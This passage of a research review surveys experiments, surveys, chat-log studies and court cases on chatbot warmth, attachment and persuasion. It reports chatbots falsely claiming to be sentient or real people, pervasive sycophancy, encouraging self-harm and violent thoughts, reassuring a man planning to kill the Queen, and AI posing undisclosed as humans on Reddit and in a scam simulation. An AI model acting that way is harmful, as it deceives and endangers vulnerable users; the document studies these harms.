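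The petition signers and donors talked to a persuader because they were paid to, which limits those experiments differently from the other two. Shoppers in the book experiment had a task of their own to finish, and people in the advice study chose what to discuss. Participants in the fundraising study earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £2 and raised an extra 21p for Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to getting people to act may be getting them to talk to the AI in the first place, because their eight strategies differed so little. A service that people already open every day would not have to pay them to talk, but none of these experiments took place on one.

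## Trials of repeated conversation over weeks

Someone who talks with a chatbot every day may grow attached to it, get bored with it, or hear an argument so often that they come to accept it. An experiment with one conversation can't show these effects, because attachment takes time to form and habituation, in which a response weakens with repetition, takes several sessions to appear.

Experiments on single conversations also cannot show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Suppose one conversation moves Daniel 10 points towards the fixed tariff and 40% of that change remains a month later, about as much as in the "levers" experiments. That means he keeps roughly 80% of it from one week to the next. If he has such a conversation every week and each one adds another 10 points, his total shift will level off at 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. If later conversations only restore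 what has faded, his total shift will never exceed 10 points.

### Four weeks with five versions of one model

The steering-vector trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence on the effects of warmth over time. It assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions of Llama, from the coldest (a steering strength of −1) to the most companionable (+1). Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half chose from a menu of personal topics, such as health and relationships, and half from a menu of policy debates. Half used a model with memory of their earlier chats. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last session. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later.

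The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, leaving out the unsteered model. It also compares personal topics with policy topics.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Effect of relationship-seeking (points) | Effect of personal topics (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6, could be chance |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2, could be chance | −4.3 |
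| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Engagement, attachment, the sense of having a friend and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a warmth strength of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. They tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be some way above or below +0.5.

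The team also placed the 100 released models on this scale. The median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of 0.28, not far below the peak. Relationship-seeking scores rose by the equivalent of about 0.4 units a year, so if the trend continued, the typical 2026 model would be past the peak. That is a rough guess, since the team tested no models from 2026. People might also respond differently to a current model than to a steered Llama with the same score.

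### Less enjoyment, more sadness at parting

Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4. Only about half of this happened because people got used to the warmth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, so people were also getting used to the colder versions and liking them better. The warmer versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more per conversation, and that benefit shrank too.

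Attachment, by contrast, grew over the weeks. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions. It rose faster with the warmer versions, widening the gap between the coldest and the warmest by about 1.2 points a week.

The difference in level is well supported, but the evidence that the gap grew is weak (P = 0.045). Most of the overall rise also came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both access to the AI and a paid daily task. Losing the paid task could have made people a little sad, but it can't explain why the warmer versions left them sadder, since everyone earned the same.

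Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions, yet they became sadder about leaving the AI. In a good friendship, we would expect understanding to deepen as the excitement fades.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting rose or fell. Both rose for 45% and fell for 18%. Another 23% grew sadder at parting while liking the AI less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate was one more for every 11 when they compared people who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking version to people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

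"Dependency" is a strong word for these trends. A person can fit the pattern by feeling slightly sadder on the final Friday than on the first, even if they had no trouble stopping and neglected nothing else.

### Reliance, confiding and saying goodbye

Warmth increased reliance slightly, by 2.71 points, and the effect was only just statistically significant (P = 0.042). The measure combined two questions. One asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, which is closer to attachment. The other asked whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Only the second concerns reliance in the sense of following advice, and the combined score can't show which of the two warmth increased.

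The topic mattered about three times as much as the AI's manner. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and this gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of the reason may be that a conversation about sleep, unlike a debate about rail ownership, gives people something to try that evening. But the gap in people's comfort with sharing personal thoughts also more than doubled, from 4 points to 9. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot about their own life may come to tell it more and depend on it more, even if the chatbot is fairly reserved.

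Participants apparently felt safe enough to confide in even the coldest versions of the AI. Their comfort with confiding was high across all versions, averaging 68 out of 100, so relationship-seeking had little room to raise it.

Because all these measures are self-reports, the team also tested behaviour. At the end of the trial, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than the others (66 points against 36). Goodbyes were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking version, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ detectably on average. After parting from the coldest version, 16% felt worse, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

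The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of about 28% after one conversation. People are often polite to machines, so the 28% gives some idea of how many goodbyes are ordinary politeness. The additional goodbyes after a month may reflect attachment, or politeness that grows with acquaintance. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-month or the one-conversation trial, so the two groups may also have differed from the start.

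### Wellbeing, and beliefs about the AI itself

After four weeks, people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI had about the same emotional and social health as people who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into a score for emotional health and another for social health. The groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The intervals rule out all but small benefits or harms over a month in the general population, but there could still be larger effects on very isolated people, or over a year.

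People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The personal group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the policy group was slightly better off. The researchers therefore think it more likely that the personal group missed a benefit than that it was directly harmed. However, the people who had only one conversation were in a separate trial, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

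Relationship-seeking did change beliefs about AI consciousness. After a month, people who had talked with the warmer versions rated AI systems 11.0 points higher for seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher for actually being conscious, although most participants still thought AI systems were not conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on belief in actual consciousness a month later.

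This shift counts as persuasion under a broad definition, even though nobody told the model to argue that AI is conscious. But it doesn't show that people accept what a warm partner tells them about other subjects. The steering vector made the model simulate emotions and claim lived experience, which gave people who took those claims at face value a reason, though a bad one, to think it was conscious. To attribute the shift to warmth itself, we would need to see the same effect on an unrelated subject, such as tariffs.

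### Who becomes dependent

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The researchers assigned participants to one of these versions and to different kinds of topic, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

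None of the assigned conditions had a statistically significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random but let participants decide how much to use the chatbot.

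Kirk and colleagues, with about twice as many participants as the other trial, did find that the AI's manner affected attachment. Their steering also changed what the model said about itself and its bond with the user, which is probably a bigger change than a livelier voice. The two trials also measured different things, and someone can be sad to lose a chatbot without meeting a stricter standard for dependence. The trials roughly agree that the chatbot's design made little difference to wellbeing within a month.

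### A chatbot that remembers

In the steering-vector trial, memory of earlier conversations did not affect how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, although they clearly noticed it. Memory did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend (3.0 points) and made AI systems in general seem more conscious (4.5 points).

Google DeepMind researchers studied memory more closely in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a profile of each person from a long survey, and the control group's had no information beyond the current conversation.

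Participants in all three groups grew steadily closer to the chatbot, at about the same rate, and their ratings of its competence and usefulness followed the same pattern. The researchers attribute these changes to repeated exposure. This is likely, but they did not randomise exposure. Every group had five conversations, so there was no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed without the conversations.

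In the steering-vector trial, by contrast, participants felt less understood over time. The two results may be compatible, because the steering-vector trial took its first weekly measurement after five conversations, by which point the DeepMind trial had already ended. Closeness could rise for a few days and then fall over several weeks.

Participants in every group disclosed more personal information each day, and the count rose about 60% faster with the chatbot that remembered them. People in that group didn't report confiding more than the other groups did, so they may not have noticed that they were disclosing more. In a final task, they also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions for using a household object, but not more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, so either could be due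 to chance.

After the first session, both personalised groups reported being less ready to take the chatbot's advice than the control group. The researchers suggest that users found it presumptuous for a new acquaintance to know so much about them. But the memory group's chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. Readiness to take advice then rose in all groups. It rose fastest in the survey group, which closed roughly half of its gap with the control group by the fifth day.

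The advice sessions may also have affected how people felt about asking others for help. Participants in the control and memory groups ended the week less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. The survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. The researchers suggest this may be because a chatbot drawing on a file of survey answers seems more like a machine and so is a poorer substitute for a friend. Five days is too short to tell whether people stopped asking other people for advice.

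### Whether opinions change

People can become attached to a chatbot without being persuaded by it. For example, someone could feel sad when their chats end for the week and still think the chatbot is wrong about tariffs.

In the policy half of the steering-vector trial, the AI argued for a policy, and participants rated their support for it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Kirk and colleagues have left the results for a separate paper. Comparing the ratings across the five versions of the AI should show whether a relationship-seeking partner changes opinions more, and whether that advantage grows over four weeks. The comparison won't isolate the effect of warmth, because the same steering also makes the model more sycophantic, so the warmest version may stop arguing for the policy as soon as someone disagrees.

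For now, the best evidence on whether influence builds up comes from the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which an everyday chatbot argued against some users' views on a universal basic income. Participants used the chatbot for four weeks before it began to argue, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Its arguments then had only a small effect overall, and seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing.

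People who had a larger number of persuasive conversations did not change their opinions more either. The researchers used participants' earlier chats to predict how often the subject would come up, then compared the third with the highest predictions, who had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, with the third with the lowest, who had 0.8. People who already trusted the chatbot moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the rest by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

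Part of this may be because the effect fades. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those who had an opening within a week, and 0.034 in the whole sample. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal, because people who had talked about the economy the day before may differ from the others. The pattern does match the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues found after single conversations.

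Users in the persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less inclined to keep using it or recommend it. They sent about as many messages as other participants, but they were being paid to. Outside a study, some might have stopped using the chatbot before any influence could accumulate.

The effect could still build up under heavier persuasion. The chatbot made only two or three passing mentions in eight weeks, far less than a weekly argument about tariffs, and the researchers did not make it especially warm. Their experiment shows that a familiar assistant has little effect when it occasionally slips in a point, but they did not test a beloved companion that raises the same point every evening.

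*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on more intensive debate, from 770 Italian adults who talked with one of four models once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed a single topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Each conversation had ten turns. Afterwards, people rated how convinced they still were of their original arguments, how much their opinion had changed and how human the AI seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

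The paper describes the dataset and does not report whether opinions changed. Other researchers can use the data to compare the four models, which the team assigned at random, but the study had no control group that talked about something else or did not talk at all. If conviction falls over four weeks, the AI may have weakened it, or people may have become tired of defending their views. The question about opinion change also doesn't record the direction, so someone who became more convinced of their original view could give the same answer as someone who moved away from it.

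Dropout is another problem, because only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered are in the final data, and those who kept returning to argue with an AI probably enjoyed it more than those who didn't. The models were also not warm partners, since they had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's first message and never to let the person change the subject.

### A week with an undisclosed AI

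One small study tracked trust over several days and then tested whether people would do what their partner asked. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage of a romance scam, in which a criminal poses as a friend or lover to gain someone's trust and then their money. The volunteers had only platonic conversations. They believed they were getting to know two people by text message over seven days. One partner was a trained human and the other was an AI instructed to pass as human. The researchers monitored the chats and told everyone the truth at the end.

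The 22 people in the analysis trusted the AI more than the human partner (P = 0.007), and the difference was clearest in emotional trust. One participant described the AI's company as "almost addictive". On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

The sample was so small that those percentages represent ten people and four. Everyone received both requests, so the comparison depends on those who agreed to only one. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four did not, the figure would be 7%. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have wanted the tool more.

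Trust and compliance were both higher with the AI, but the study didn't establish that one led to the other. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, so it had far more contact with them before making its request. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part as one of their regular duties, and they may have been less attentive than a friend, or than a criminal with money at stake. Participants also thought both partners were human, so the study didn't measure how much they would have done for a partner they knew was a chatbot.

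## Surveys and records of real use

Almost everyone in the experiments so far had signed up for a study, and most were paid to take part. Surveys and conversation logs show more of what people do when no researcher has arranged the conversation. However, survey respondents may forget a chat or prefer not to mention it, and logs don't record what users did after closing the app.

### Who uses chatbots for company or support

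The figures depend heavily on which uses are counted. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports a February 2026 survey that asked American adults what they ever use chatbots for. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42%, while 20% used them for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Young adults are more likely to seek support, as the title of Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* indicates.

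Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classified 27% of American adults who use the internet as "companion users". The polling firm YouGov had recruited 4,031 people from online panels and weighted them to match the population. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the qualifying uses included asking for personal advice and simply amusing oneself, as well as romantic chat and company when lonely. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults used chatbots for fun, so entertainment may account for much of the 27%. A third of the companion users, or about 9% of all the adults surveyed, considered AI a friend.

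Before their steering-vector trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, asking about companionship, social interaction and emotional support together. A third had used AI for at least one of these in the past year, mostly general assistants, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The odds of such use fell by about 2% with each year of age. At that rate, the odds for a 60-year-old are less than half those for a 20-year-old. The sample matched the census, but these people had also volunteered for a month of conversations with an AI, so they may have been keener on chatbots than the average Briton.

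The newest figures for teenagers come from Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, compared with 54% who had got help with schoolwork. Kirk and colleagues cite far higher estimates, including reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI for companionship. The gap is too large to come from sampling error, so the surveys probably define companionship very differently.

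| Survey | People | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Companionship, ever | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn 2025 | US teenagers | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
| Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | US adults online | Any of several social, emotional or entertaining uses | 27% |
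| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |

Frequent users are much more likely to use chatbots for company. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 66% of people who used AI daily were companion users, compared with 30% of those who used it a few times a year. Kirk's team found a similar pattern in Britain. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether emotional conversations bring people back or whether frequent users simply use chatbots for more things, including company.

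### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A chatbot may try to persuade people even when nobody has told it to. *Spontaneous Persuasion*, the 2026 audit that compared the techniques of models and people, measured how often this happens. The researchers took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums (on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations) and turned each post into a question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing, and one of five models replied. The researchers ran each combination twice, once with an instruction to be persuasive and once without, for a total of 6,000 conversations. Another model then checked the replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

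Of 7,657 AI replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique. Only 63% of human comments on the same posts contained one, possibly because people wrote shorter comments. The most common technique in the AI replies was logical appeal, which appeared in 69%. In the researchers' opening example, a model tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, which is classed as social proof. By that standard, it is hard to write a helpful answer that doesn't count as persuasive. The researchers caution that a message containing a technique is not necessarily persuasive.

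Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% of replies overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common there. Compliments rose by 16 percentage points when the simulated user told a personal story. The models were therefore warmest in the conversations where a real user would most likely be vulnerable. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 points more often than the average model, while Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9 points more often. Developers' training choices probably explain much of the difference between models.

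The audit also suggests that results from the persuasion experiments may not carry over to everyday use. When the researchers told the models to persuade, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. An ordinary assistant apparently leaves people more room to think for themselves than the chatbots in most experiments did. But no real person took part in the audit, so it can't show whether all that encouragement makes users more likely to take the advice that comes with it.

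### How common emotional conversations are

Developers can count conversations directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", meaning that people want emotional support, advice or companionship. This is compatible with the much higher survey figures because surveys count people rather than conversations. If someone has 200 chats a year and six are about a failing marriage, only 3% of their chats are affective, but a survey would count them as someone who uses AI for emotional support.

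A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that over a million users a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is well under 1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ordinary conversations with AI for signs that the chatbot was undermining the user's judgement. About 40% of the conversations were about technical subjects such as software, where this risk was minimal. Across all conversations, 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers found evidence that such distortion had occurred in 0.048%, and that the user's actions had been distorted in 0.018%. The narrow margins of error imply a sample of more than a million conversations. On a service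 with 100 million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000.

These rates could be too low, because a log records a distorted belief or a regretted action only if the user mentions it to the chatbot. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may never tell it. The rates are also per conversation, so they don't show whether the 48,000 cases involve 48,000 people or a much smaller group of heavy users.

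### Logs from people who came to harm

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages, an average of about 20,600 each, from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some participants responded to public announcements or heard about the study from others, and the rest came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Their figures therefore describe conversations that went badly wrong, and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

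A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories that the researchers had developed by reading the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's agreement with the researchers was moderate, and only slightly lower than their agreement with each other. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80%.

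Sycophancy is clearly too common to explain by itself why these 19 people became deluded. Moore and colleagues describe it as saturating these conversations, but they have no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. In the spoken debates about feminism, the great majority of conversations with ordinary volunteers were sycophantic too, although that study labelled whole conversations rather than messages, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Claims to be sentient are a better candidate, since an assistant is unlikely to make them in ordinary use, such as answering questions about spreadsheets.

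In the logs, conversations also went on for substantially longer after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. These messages tended to appear near claims that the chatbot was sentient or a person. Affection may keep people talking, and a chatbot playing a devoted partner may easily start claiming an inner life. But users may also become affectionate on evenings when they are lonely and have hours to spare, so loneliness could explain both the affection and the length. Moore's team accept that affection could be either a cause or a result of long conversations. They also suggest that safeguards may weaken as conversations get longer.

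The farewell experiment assigned replies at random, and Jessie's declaration of devotion kept people in the conversation for less than a minute. But they had only just met the companion, while some people in the logs had exchanged thousands of messages with theirs.

The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots usually acknowledged the users' feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. A chatbot that agrees with users about everything else may also have trouble disagreeing when they say something dangerous.

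### A secret experiment on Reddit

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by having AI accounts join debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and the researchers did not tell them that some commenters were machines. In a preliminary abstract, the researchers claimed that their bots were substantially better than people at changing opinions.

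The main ethical objection was that the users had not consented to an experiment and believed they were arguing with other people. Reddit threatened legal action, the abstract disappeared from the internet, and the university said the researchers would not publish their findings, so other researchers can't check how the team measured persuasion or which human comments they used for comparison.

Even if the claim is right, it applies to an unusual setting. Nobody paid the forum's users to read the arguments, but they had gone there to ask for some. A political campaign or an advertiser usually has to reach people who haven't asked for any.

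### Whether attention is the real limit

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A chatbot can produce arguments for almost nothing, so if arguments were the main expense, the saving should be much larger than 25% to 52%.

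CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies and keep 170 to 340 people engaged that long.

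Tadepalli also points to the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90%, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots because the advertisements were not conversations. Many other things can also make polls wrong, so a one-point shift towards the Republicans could easily have gone unnoticed. The reply rate is more convincing because it measures the step that Simon considers hard.

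The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that an everyday chatbot has few opportunities to discuss politics. They chose universal basic income because it is relevant to many ordinary conversations about work and money, but only a third of users in the persuasion group had come across the subject after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had come across the subject, but the chatbot had raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations. Other subjects would have offered fewer opportunities, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

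Users of commercial chatbots don't seem to discuss elections much either. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, with the midterms approaching. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01%, or roughly 25, the user asked for a voting recommendation. The researchers add that people who do bring up politics are probably the most politically engaged, and so the hardest to persuade.

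Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result, because even the users who saw an argument changed their views far less than people assigned a single conversation about basic income. The effect may have faded, which would explain some of that gap. The brevity of the chatbot's remarks probably explains much of the rest, although it is much easier to get someone's attention for two sentences than for ten minutes.

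An earlier test on the same platform supports this. In the third week, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to present social media in a positive light shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot people already used could therefore change their opinions when they had a reason to stay on the subject.

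### People who are already listening

One reply to Simon is that millions of people already give chatbots their attention, so a company that runs a popular one does not need to text strangers to get it. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that 64% of the American teenagers surveyed by Pew had used a chatbot and that more than a quarter did so daily. More than half of those daily users talked to one at least several times a day.

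A chatbot still needs the right subject to come up before it can persuade someone, and some subjects come up more often than others. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 11% of companion users, or about 3% of all the adults surveyed, had used AI to explore who or what to vote for, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. But 67% of the companion users had used it for health and lifestyle advice, 41% for finances and 31% for family issues. Someone who asks a chatbot which tariff to choose has already raised the subject, is paying attention and wants a recommendation. The shoppers in the sponsored-book experiment were in much the same position, and a chatbot told to persuade them more than doubled the share who picked a sponsored title.

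The attention argument is therefore strong for political campaigns and much weaker for commercial or personal advice. Velez and colleagues studied a subject that few people ask about, so their small effect is a poor guide to how much a chatbot could sway someone who asks about savings or medication. The surveys don't settle that either, because they record whether people sought advice, but not whether the chatbot favoured a particular answer or whether people followed it.

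If attention is scarce, warmth could matter more for bringing people back than for winning a single argument, but obvious persuasion may drive them away. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 conversations from their experiment and generated two replies to each, using the stealthy instruction for one and an openly persuasive instruction for the other. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealthy replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Even the stealthy chatbot made users slightly less willing to keep using the platform. A company that depends on daily visits therefore has a commercial reason to keep its persuasion mild, at least on subjects where users are likely to notice.

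## Case reports of chatbots that claimed affection

Court papers and news reports can follow one person from the first message to the last, unlike surveys and logs, which describe many users at once. In each of the four cases below, a chatbot declared love or took part in romantic or sexual conversation, and the user later died or committed a crime. The evidence ranges from a judge's findings after six days of psychiatric testimony to allegations that no court has tested.

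### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) quotes from Chail's conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on Replika.

Chail joined Replika on 2 December. Three days later, he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so, and on 22 December it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned. But Sarai also said that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it told him it would never let him die, yet agreed that they would be united in death. It was also inconsistent about itself, saying on 18 December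 that it was "a robot through and through" and the next day that their love was real.

Chail had the idea before he used the chatbot. He told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021. He applied for military and police jobs that spring, some of them to get closer to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he opened the app.

Two psychiatrists who had treated Chail thought he had been psychotic, but the prosecution's psychiatrist thought he had not. The prosecution's psychiatrist and one of the other psychiatrists thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. Chail said that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. Hilliard accepted that by the day of the offence Chail was psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. Hilliard made no finding on how far Sarai's replies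 had contributed.

Chail told police he gave up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this and attributed the remark to Sarai. If the psychiatrists were also right, the chatbot both encouraged the attack and helped to stop it. Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and five more on licence, and ordered that he stay in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

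### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the events for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using his family's accounts and the full chat transcript, which is only about a thousand words long. Meta had created the chatbot, "Big sis Billie", as a supportive older sister and made it available on Facebook Messenger.

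Wongbandue at first called the chatbot his sister and said it should visit him. It asked whether he was hinting at something more, and later said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". He replied that they should meet first. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code.

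He had suffered a stroke in 2017, and his wife had booked a dementia screening because of his recent bouts of confusion. She and their daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and the family says police officers told them they couldn't stop him. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

The conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name, near a blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. Nobody can now know how Wongbandue understood these labels. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. This is plausible, because he repeatedly asked whether it was real before he agreed to go.

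Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. After Reuters asked about Meta's internal rules, the company removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after Wongbandue died, Big sis Billie was still proposing dates to a Reuters reporter.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

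Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide after using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that he had been struggling with his mental health, that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. The complaint calls his death the predictable result of months of manipulation, according to a summary by Tech Justice Law, which represents the family. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

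Character.AI declined to discuss the suit with Reuters, but Horwitz reports that the company says it prominently tells users its characters aren't real people and has safeguards for children. The *Order* from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida shows that the company, its founders, Google and its parent, Alphabet, all asked for dismissal.

In May 2025 the court let most of the case continue, including the claims of wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling doesn't establish what happened, because at this stage the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim.

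The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, with 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Google and Character.AI settled several similar suits at the same time. The filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), and the settlement left unanswered what the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* links its troubles partly to litigation, and KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* names Disney as the intended buyer at the time.

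### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

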